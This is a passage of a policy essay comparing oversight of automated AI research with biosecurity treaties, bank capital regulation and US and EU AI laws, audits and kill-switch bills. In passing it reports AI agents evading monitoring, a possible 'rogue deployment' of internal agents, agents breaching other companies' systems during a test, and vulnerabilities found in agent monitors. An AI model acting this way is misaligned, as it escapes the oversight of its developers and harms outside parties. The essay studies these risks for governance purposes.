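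Some vagueness is unavoidable once regulators abandon the older system, which relied partly on lists of named pathogens. With a list, scientists know exactly which work is covered, but dangers nobody thought of are left out. A rule about outcomes can cover those dangers too, though people may be unsure when it applies. Anyone who writes a trigger for AI research faces the same choice. The tuberculosis projects suggest that officials who are unsure will stop too much research, at least at first. Those projects were apparently still on hold in late November, since NIH had said that the pause would last until it had set its own requirements.

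Privately funded research is still outside the ban. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping it would require new legislation. The policy "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks but does not require them to. It also permits purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. A White House group will monitor the use of AI in biology instead, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

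### A weapons treaty without inspectors

National rules cannot restrain a government that wants to break them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 188 member states but no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

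Imperiale and Casadevall argue that verification is lacking partly because a weapons programme is hard to recognise. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. A few stolen cells can also grow into a large stock, so inspectors would learn very little from the kind of accounts kept for nuclear material such as plutonium. Model weights pose a similar problem because they can be copied.

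The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, but American scientists disagreed about the evidence, and some found the meat story plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in 1988. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then took a team to the city, and they worked out where the victims had been on the day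 of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that victims had breathed in the spores.

The accident killed dozens of people in a large city, yet it took 13 years to get an admission. The treaty gave no outsider the right to inspect. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who reached Britain in 1989. An AI experiment that went wrong inside a secret state project might leave no bodies or tissue samples, so outsiders would probably depend even more on people willing to talk.

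Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to give the treaty some means of verification. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Other governments also had objections, but the American refusal ended the talks.

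The first American argument was partly right, because visits to declared sites would have missed a laboratory that a government kept off the list, as happened with Iraq's nuclear programme. But investigators with a right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have questioned doctors and examined victims, and a Soviet refusal would itself have been informative. The worry about commercial secrets would be at least as strong for AI.

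Imperiale and Casadevall point out that no state is known to have attacked another with a biological weapon in the first 50 years of the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty may have strengthened the taboo against using such weapons, but it clearly did not stop the Soviet Union from building them. For AI research, building is the stage that matters, because the danger could arise before anyone decides to use the result.

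### Mirror life

The most recent act of restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and natural predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

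In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror organism unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, thought it was at least a decade away. The American policy of July 2026 included the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomed this as in line with the scientists' views. No government had made creating them illegal by September, according to Huxiu, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it.

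The warning led to a government rule in 19 months, which is fast compared with most of this history. But the scientists gave up relatively little by stopping, since no company's income depended on mirror bacteria and no laboratory was close to making them. AI developers, by contrast, expect to earn a great deal from automating research. Governments could still set a limit before anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, though they would probably have much less than a decade to do it.

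## What does bank regulation show about trusting firms' own risk models?

Someone would have to judge when a company had reached any limit on AI research, and for now the companies do that themselves. Bank regulators have long experience with a similar arrangement, in which they let large banks estimate their own risks and used those estimates to decide how much capital each bank needed to absorb losses. The results are unusually well documented because regulators later gave many banks the same test and compared the answers.

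### How banks came to set their own requirements

A bank's capital is the funding it does not have to repay, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its loans and investments, each multiplied by a weight that reflects its risk, so a $100 mortgage with a weight of 35% counts as $35. International standards require capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets.

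These standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators. Its first set, agreed in 1988, used a few fixed risk weights to determine how much capital banks needed. A loan to a shaky company needed no more capital than a loan to a solid one, so banks had a reason to prefer the riskier loan, which paid more interest. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks with a supervisor's approval instead use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default and how much the bank would lose if that happened.

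Like banks, AI companies argue that they should judge their own models because the firm taking a risk knows it best. But a bank that estimates a lower risk can hold less capital and lend more for each dollar its shareholders put in. Basel II therefore rewarded low estimates whether they were accurate or too optimistic, and outsiders had trouble telling which they were.

### Different answers for the same loans

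In June 2012, average risk weights ranged from 11% at one bank to 62% at another, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). Much of the gap was legitimate, because some banks held safer assets. To isolate the rest, the Committee asked 32 large banks to rate the credit risk of the same governments, banks and companies.

It then estimated how each bank's answers would change a capital ratio of 10%. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would move by less than one percentage point. The largest changes would be about two points in either direction, so two banks with identical loans and capital could report ratios of about 8%, which would look as if the bank had nothing to spare, and 12%, which would look comfortable. The estimate is rough because it assumes that each bank treated its other loans to such borrowers in the same way.

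The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed on how risky each one was, most of all for governments, which rarely default and so provide little data.

Trading portfolios gave similar results. In a test of 15 banks, the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) traced about a quarter of the variation to extra multipliers that supervisors had imposed, usually without telling the public. The Committee's second *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report (2013) followed up with 17 banks and found that capital requirements for the most diversified portfolios typically deviated from the average by 24% to 30%. Most of this deviation came from the banks' modelling choices, such as how many years of market data to use.

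The Committee did not know the true risk of the loans, so these comparisons do not show which banks were right or that any of them cheated. It also considered some variety healthy, because banks using the same model could all make the same mistake at once. But a figure that depends this much on who calculates it is a poor basis for a legal minimum.

### Five investment banks and a voluntary supervisor

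The closest precedent for today's oversight of AI companies is a programme that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started in 2004. No American regulator then supervised the big investment banks as whole groups. The SEC offered to let their brokerage arms calculate capital with their own mathematical models if the banks volunteered for group-wide supervision. Five firms without another main regulator joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The offer was attractive partly because the European Union was about to restrict foreign firms that had no group-wide supervisor at home.

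Bear Stearns collapsed in a single week in March 2008, and JP Morgan agreed to buy it with support from the Federal Reserve. By its own figures, Bear had met the SEC's capital requirement throughout. Shortly before that week, it also held $21 billion in cash and assets it could easily sell, while the SEC required $5 billion. The SEC's test assumed that a firm in trouble could still borrow against good collateral, but lenders refused to lend to Bear even on those terms.

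The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) reports that supervisors knew Bear Stearns's holdings of mortgage securities had grown for years and exceeded its internal limits. They knew that the firm had too few risk managers, that some lacked expertise in mortgages, and that it was slow to update its models. They discussed these problems with Bear but did not make it reduce the risk. They also let the five firms' internal auditors do checks that the rules reserved for external auditors, and the SEC approved four of the firms before its staff had finished inspecting them.

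By late September the programme had almost no firms left to supervise. Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, the SEC's chairman, Cox (2008), announced that the programme was ending and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". Firms could leave whenever they liked, which he believed had weakened the supervisors' authority from the start.

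That explanation was convenient for the SEC because the blame fell on a gap in the law. The SEC Office of Inspector General did not claim that poor supervision caused Bear's collapse, and Citigroup needed a government rescue that autumn even though its supervision by the Federal Reserve was compulsory. Still, the two accounts are consistent. The inspector general found that staff behaved as if they had no mandate to demand more capital from a firm that met the minimum. Supervisors who depend on a firm's consent have good reason to behave that way. AI testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute are in a similar position, because a developer can withhold its next model.

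### How regulators repaired the system

After the crisis, regulators still let banks use internal models, but they strengthened some existing checks and added new ones, most of which rely less on the bank's own judgement.

Backtesting, the oldest check, compares a model's forecasts with what happened. A trading model might forecast a loss that the bank is expected to exceed on only one day in a hundred. If the model is accurate, the bank would have two or three larger losses over a year of 250 trading days. Under the Basel standards, five or more can raise the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more normally lead the supervisor to presume that the model is faulty. Even with daily data, this works only moderately well. If large losses come twice as often as the model forecasts, the bank still has about a 44% chance of having fewer than five in a year.

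Stress tests estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession or market crash. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The Federal Reserve now uses its own models for its annual test, so a bank cannot improve its result by changing its own models. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted changes meant to make the test more transparent. Every year it will invite public comments on the scenarios and on major changes to the models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who opposed the changes, said they would significantly weaken the test, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Public comment may expose errors in the Federal Reserve's models, but a bank that knows the test in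 advance can arrange its business to pass.

Examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks, and some people want the same arrangement for AI companies. Examiners can see a problem long before it appears in published accounts, but they have to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Its own model had shown too much exposure to rising interest rates, and the bank had responded by changing the model's assumptions. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

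In case everything else fails, a large bank must have a resolution plan, or "living will", that explains how it could go through bankruptcy without bringing down others. In 2016 American regulators rejected the plans of five big banks. When Wells Fargo's revised plan also fell short, they temporarily barred the bank from some kinds of expansion. A plan may still go unused in a crisis. When Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead of carrying out the plan that regulators had spent years preparing.

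### The output floor

The most direct answer to unreliable models is the output floor, which the Basel Committee's members agreed in December 2017 as part of Basel III, the reforms that followed the crisis. Under the floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method would give:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model result) and (72.5% × standard result)

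Suppose a bank's model gives risk-weighted assets of 50 where the standard method gives 100. Under the floor, the bank must count 72.5, so its 8% capital requirement rises from 4 to 5.8. If its model gave 80, the floor would have no effect. A model can therefore save a bank at most 27.5% of the standard requirement, as the Bundesbank (2018) explains. Some countries wanted to give banks' models more weight, while others wanted to constrain them further. The argument over the floor's level delayed the whole agreement by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*.

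Because the standard method is crude, the floor makes a bank with very safe loans hold more capital than they need. Once the floor applies, replacing a risky loan with a safer one of the same type may not reduce the requirement, which brings back the problem that internal models were supposed to solve. Regulators accepted some of this inaccuracy to limit how far a bank could be wrong in its own favour.

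A floor also has to be independent of the models it limits. The Basel Committee found that an earlier floor, for complex credit trades, varied more between banks than the results it was meant to constrain, because banks also calculated the floor with their own models.

### Common rules without a treaty

The Basel Committee has no legal power over any country. Central bank governors from the main industrial countries set it up in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. Its members agree on standards by consensus, and each government then decides whether to write them into its own law.

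Supervisory colleges apply the same informal approach to individual banks. The supervisor in a bank's home country regularly brings together supervisors from the other countries where the bank operates to share information and plan for a crisis. An early college, formed in 1987 to watch the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, shows the limits of this approach. The bank had split itself between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and ran much of its business from London, so no supervisor was responsible for the whole group. Regulators did not close it until 1991, after years of large-scale fraud.

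The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to watch for dangers across the financial system. It can't give orders, but each year it publishes a list of the roughly thirty banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators require those banks to hold extra capital. Its members also agree to let other members review their rules.

Governments follow these standards largely because their banks want to do business abroad. A country can refuse a foreign bank permission to open branches if it considers the bank's home supervision too weak. The European Union put similar pressure on the American investment banks in 2004, and they quickly accepted supervision, although it turned out to be poor. Market access can make a country adopt a system of oversight without guaranteeing that the system will be run well.

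Peer review can also embarrass members that depart from the Basel Committee's standards, because the Committee publishes grades for how closely each member follows them. In 2014 it graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, mainly because of concessions in the EU's rules on credit risk. The EU disputed parts of the assessment and kept several of the concessions, and no other country closed its market to European banks.

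The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, can put stronger pressure on countries. Teams from other countries assess each member's laws and how well they work. FATF can put countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list" until they carry out an agreed plan, and it puts the worst cases on a "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea. Foreign banks then treat business with a listed country as riskier. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and completed 34 required actions before it came off in 2022.

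Powerful countries have much less to fear from FATF's lists. In 2016 FATF's assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, but the country stayed off the lists. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, yet Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia failed that year and the next. A similar list for AI could put pressure on a small country that hosted a reckless developer, but it would do far less to restrain the United States or China.

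### Late and diluted rules

Basel III shows how slowly even willing governments act. Its 2017 reforms were due to take effect in January 2022, but by December 2026 the three most important Western jurisdictions had each delayed or changed them.

| Jurisdiction | Timing | Treatment of the output floor |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Most rules in force since January 2025, trading rules repeatedly postponed | Rises from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030 |
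| United Kingdom | Start postponed to January 2027 | Phased in, reaching 72.5% in 2030 |
| United States | Final vote expected in December 2026 | Not included in the March 2026 proposal |

At the EU's starting floor of 50%, the bank in the earlier example would have needed no extra capital. EY notes that the EU also applies the floor mainly to a banking group as a whole, not to each subsidiary.

The United States has changed direction most sharply. A 2023 plan would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19%, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Banks campaigned against the plan, and regulators withdrew it. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) sets out their replacement, which is stricter than Basel III in one respect. It would stop the largest banks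 from using internal models for the risk that borrowers default, though they could still use them for trading losses.

Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, objected that the capital proposal turns the floor for trading risk into a ceiling. If the standard method gives 100, a bank whose own model gives 50 would count 50, and a bank whose model gives 130 would count only 100. He counted more than 20 significant ways in which the proposal is weaker than the international agreement, and feared that it could set off a "race to the bottom". He also noted that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by over 30%.

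Supporters of the proposal also have a reasonable argument. The Federal Reserve (2026) maintains that many existing requirements restricted lending and pushed business to less regulated firms without making banks much safer. The R Street Institute adds that investors judge a bank's risk faster than any committee can. Bear Stearns offers some support for this. By March 2008 investors were demanding much higher interest on its bonds, while its official capital ratio still looked healthy. But those investors had not prevented the danger from building up, and their loss of confidence finally brought the firm down.

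The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by six votes to one. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The EU has cited American delays as a reason to postpone its own trading rules. AI developers and their governments would have an even stronger reason to wait for each other if they were racing.

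### What AI regulators could borrow, and what they lack

A frontier safety framework is in some ways like a bank's internal model, but with no standard method to compare it against. The equivalent of the output floor would be a set of minimum safeguards that applied however low a company judged its own risk. Regulators would need a simple outside measure to decide which companies had to meet them, perhaps the amount of compute a company uses for AI research. A company's own estimate of how much AI speeds up its research would be unsuitable for the same reason that banks' own models made a bad floor.

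AI regulators could copy the test portfolios more easily. A regulator could ask every developer to assess the same openly downloadable model under its own framework, then compare the results. This would cost little and reveal no trade secrets about unreleased models. If one company found a dangerous capability where another found none, the public would learn how much the result depends on who does the assessment. As with the banks, developers might well agree on which of two models is more dangerous but disagree about whether either has crossed a threshold.

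But bank supervisors have evidence for checking risk models that AI supervisors lack. Banks record gains and losses every trading day, loans go bad every month, and markets put a price on a bank's debt, so a badly wrong model often becomes obvious within a few years. An AI company's share price is a much poorer signal, because it mostly reflects expected profits and leaves out much of the harm that would fall on others.

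Catastrophic AI failures are also too rare to backtest. Suppose five developers operate for ten years, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe every year. The chance of no catastrophe would be about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). If the annual risk were only 0.1%, it would be about 95%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which figure was right. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 1% would take about 300 company-years without a catastrophe, and the models would change completely many times in that period.

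Smaller failures provide more data. A company could forecast how often its agents will get around a restriction, and an outside body could check the forecast against the logs. This check would expose a developer that consistently underestimates ordinary misbehaviour. It would be less informative about a new kind of failure, such as the one that brought down Bear Stearns while it still met its supervisor's requirements.

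## What can one country's regulators and auditors do?

A government's tools for regulating an AI research loop vary widely in strength. The milder ones require a company to disclose what it is doing, report accidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. A government can also require outside audits, station supervisors inside the company, or forbid some work without a licence. Existing American and European laws rely mostly on the milder tools, and lawmakers wrote those laws mainly for products that reach customers.

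### What companies must already disclose

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, address internal deployment more explicitly than the other laws and bills that Kwon and Casper compared. Both require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The EU AI Act is a broader law on AI products. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply with it, and lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

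| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Risk review before "extensive" use | Same, for models with some link to the state | Probably covered, but untested |
| Updates | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | When capabilities change materially |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any stage of a model's life |

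Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules, one of which is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensive" use, and a company can go from having a few researchers try a model to having it run most experiments without any clear point at which its use became extensive.

Another gap is that the rules rely on checks at fixed moments, while internal models change all the time. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, but the company itself decides which changes are big enough to report. A faster loop would make this worse. In the projection by Chan, Winter and colleagues, the fifth and sixth doublings of software quality after full automation would both happen within one quarter.

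The last gap is information, because regulators cannot ask about models they do not know exist. New York makes large developers register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have let officials request code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applied only to release outside the company, so it would not have affected a developer that kept the model to itself.

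European law may reach further. Pistillo (2025, updated 2026) points out in the legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying a system "for own use". The Act would then cover a developer that gave an internal research agent to staff in its Paris office, and it might also cover one that ran the agent in California and sent the results to Paris.

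The rules for general-purpose models are harder to apply because they start when a developer places a model "on the market". But one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that guide its interpretation) treats a model as on the market once the developer builds it into one of its own systems and puts that system into service. This describes most AI research agents, since a model needs tools and access to computers to run experiments.

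The main counterargument is that the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and a developer could say that this covers AI research. Kwon and Casper reply that the exemption is meant for work such as building models to study safety, and that speeding up commercial product development should not qualify. Their reading is more natural, but Pistillo treats the question as open. A developer could also try to avoid the Act altogether by keeping its research agent and the results away from European staff.

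### What a regulator should ask for

None of these rules says precisely which facts about internal use a company must report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures. Some track how much of the research AI does, and others track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. They suggest that governments collect four of the measures confidentially:

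- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run
- how often, and how seriously, AI systems have tried to subvert the company's research
- how the company divides its compute between different research activities
- what share of research spending goes on compute instead of staff

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A company that spends $12 billion on compute for research and $4 billion on researchers has a compute share of 75%. If the share rises to 85%, AI may be replacing researchers, or the company may just have bought more chips. The rise is stronger evidence of replacement if the company's AI agents are also making more of the important decisions.

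Another of the 14 measures is the defect rate of AI-produced work, broken down by how closely people checked it. Suppose 2% of the changes people reviewed were faulty, against 6% of unreviewed changes. If the unreviewed share grew from 20% to 80%, the overall defect rate would rise from 2.8% to 5.2%, even though the model had not got worse. A regulator who saw only the overall rate might blame the model, when the cause was that people were reviewing less of its work.

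*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests some simpler questions. Do agents usually work without human direction for seconds, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review? Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? A regulator would learn a good deal from the answers about whether people or AI agents are running the loop.

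Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing the answers carries some risk, because news that a company has shifted a lot of compute to internal research could push rivals to do the same. They recommend high-level summaries for the public and fuller reports for regulators. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, favours publishing more because it thinks most frontier developers in the United States and China already understand the general technical trends. But it would make only information about risk management compulsory and let companies decide whether to publish the rest. Anthropic redacted METR's most informative evidence, which suggests that voluntary publication would leave out much of what a regulator needs.

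### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Governments should at least learn from incident reports when a loop has gone wrong, but IFP points out that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. It covers loss of control of a model only if someone is injured or killed. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents in the Hugging Face breach broke into other companies' systems, but they injured nobody, and the breach began during a test.

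The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when the model is never released. In the United States, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would cover internal models that have shown they can materially speed up AI research without being prompted to, so a capability would be reportable before it caused any harm. Ordinary incident reports arrive only after a failure, and a regulator who has never seen normal operations will struggle to tell whether the failure was a fluke.

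Employees can fill in some of what the reports leave out. California protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. New York's law has no equivalent. An engineer who builds automated research tools but has no formal role in safety may not be protected in either state.

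California's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, and contact with METR was part of the dispute over OpenAI's October firings. A federal bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen protection for people who report security weaknesses, legal violations or dangers to the public, but Congress has not passed it.

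### How deep an audit can go

An auditor can check a company's claims against evidence that isn't public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of auditing. At level 1, the best that existed when they wrote in January, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly judge only particular systems. At level 2, which they recommend as the near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

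For a research loop, auditing the whole company matters more than testing a model again. The auditor would need to examine the model and its training, see how the company allocates compute, read the records of its safety decisions and interview staff. Otherwise a company could pass with a well-behaved model while its agents ran experiments that nobody reviewed. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, since a model can change within days of the auditor's visit.

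METR ran the largest trial of this kind of access for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how they used those models. The assessment covered February and March, when internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

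The trial showed that competing companies can give the same outsider access to their best models. It also produced a warning that no company had an obvious commercial reason to issue. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR could not require any of them to improve its monitoring. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

Closer inspection can reveal more specific faults. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator could make such exercises a condition of using agents for research.

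Auditors who depend on AI companies for their income may go easy on them. Brundage and colleagues propose rules against shopping around for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and other ways of paying for audits. They also want a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that inspects the accountants of American public companies. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits, but this does not make the safeguards less sensible.

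### Supervisors who stay in the building

Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, and IFP wants CAISI to be able to post its own staff there. Unlike auditors, who leave when the audit ends, supervisors would stay, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants and the examiners at large banks. They could watch the company decide to give its agents new permissions, and ask about it the same day. In a fast-moving loop, they might otherwise only read about the decision two models later.

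Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, where several of the AI companies are based, supports placing independent monitors inside them. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called such monitors "one of the most promising suggestions" and said they should be compulsory for every company.

Finding enough supervisors would be difficult. IFP recommends that CAISI have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget of about $10 million. Placing ten supervisors at each of five developers would take up more than a quarter of the recommended staff. The supervisors would also need their own AI tools to follow the work of thousands of agents.

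### Licences and stop orders

Governments can also require companies to get permission before they act. The most ambitious American version is Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, modelled on the licensing of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and companies would need approval again every ten years. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework does not define "AI company". A decision every ten years would also do little to control a loop unless the new authority watched closely between decisions.

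Narrower bills deal with particular models, but many of them apply too late. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model before its first release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the reviews would look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company might have used the model in its own research for months before release.

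The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Two members of the House introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

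The proposed penalties for defying an emergency order are up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A company might still decide to pay, so the government would also need a way to enforce the order directly. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest working with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs. Unlike shutting down a whole model, this would let hospitals and businesses that rely on the model keep using it.

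To control a loop, a licence would have to apply before a company trained a model or used it for research. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention two ways to do this. Independent evaluators could test a model before internal deployment, or the government could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit is a form of pacing, and would require a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate.

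### The order of June 2026

The American government has already taken powerful models offline, though not under any of these proposals. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government for up to 30 days. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

Later that month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes that the department cited national security concerns without defining them. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone for several weeks, probably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,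 reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it because officials thought it had similar capabilities.

So a government does not always need a new law or years of preparation to stop a company from offering a model. But the companies had no published threshold for which models would be affected, and no published conditions for getting a restriction lifted. Officials who can act on undefined concerns can also treat one company more harshly than another, and outsiders would have trouble showing that the difference was unfair.

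The order also targeted the wrong stage for controlling research. It restricted who could use the models, but cutting off customers does not stop a company's remaining staff from using a model to build its successor, and could even free up compute for that work.

### The bills before Congress

Several proposals in Congress would give such powers a legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main ones, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further.

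| Proposal | Main tool | Main limitation for a research loop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, reports on internal use, power to block models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A company may use a model for research long before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on capability growth | Most measures start only after 18 months |
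| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence and its listed "precursors", pause on advanced development | Depends on where the law draws the line |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. It would require developers to explain how they review risks before internal deployment, send the Commerce Department confidential reports on internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The original bill would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep stricter rules.

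The SAFE AI Act would do the most to control a loop without banning it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Transformer, the government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The bill's delayed start is a serious weakness. If Congress passed it on the day a company fully automated its research, progress would be more than ten times faster before most of the law took effect, according to the projection by Chan, Winter and colleagues.

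A ban would spare officials from judging each model, but they would still have to decide what it covers. Companies already use AI throughout their research, so a ban on all automated research would outlaw current practice. If the ban covered only complete automation, companies could easily escape it by keeping one person in the process. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) similarly criticizes the existing bill's list of precursors. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement will be a priority in the next Congress.

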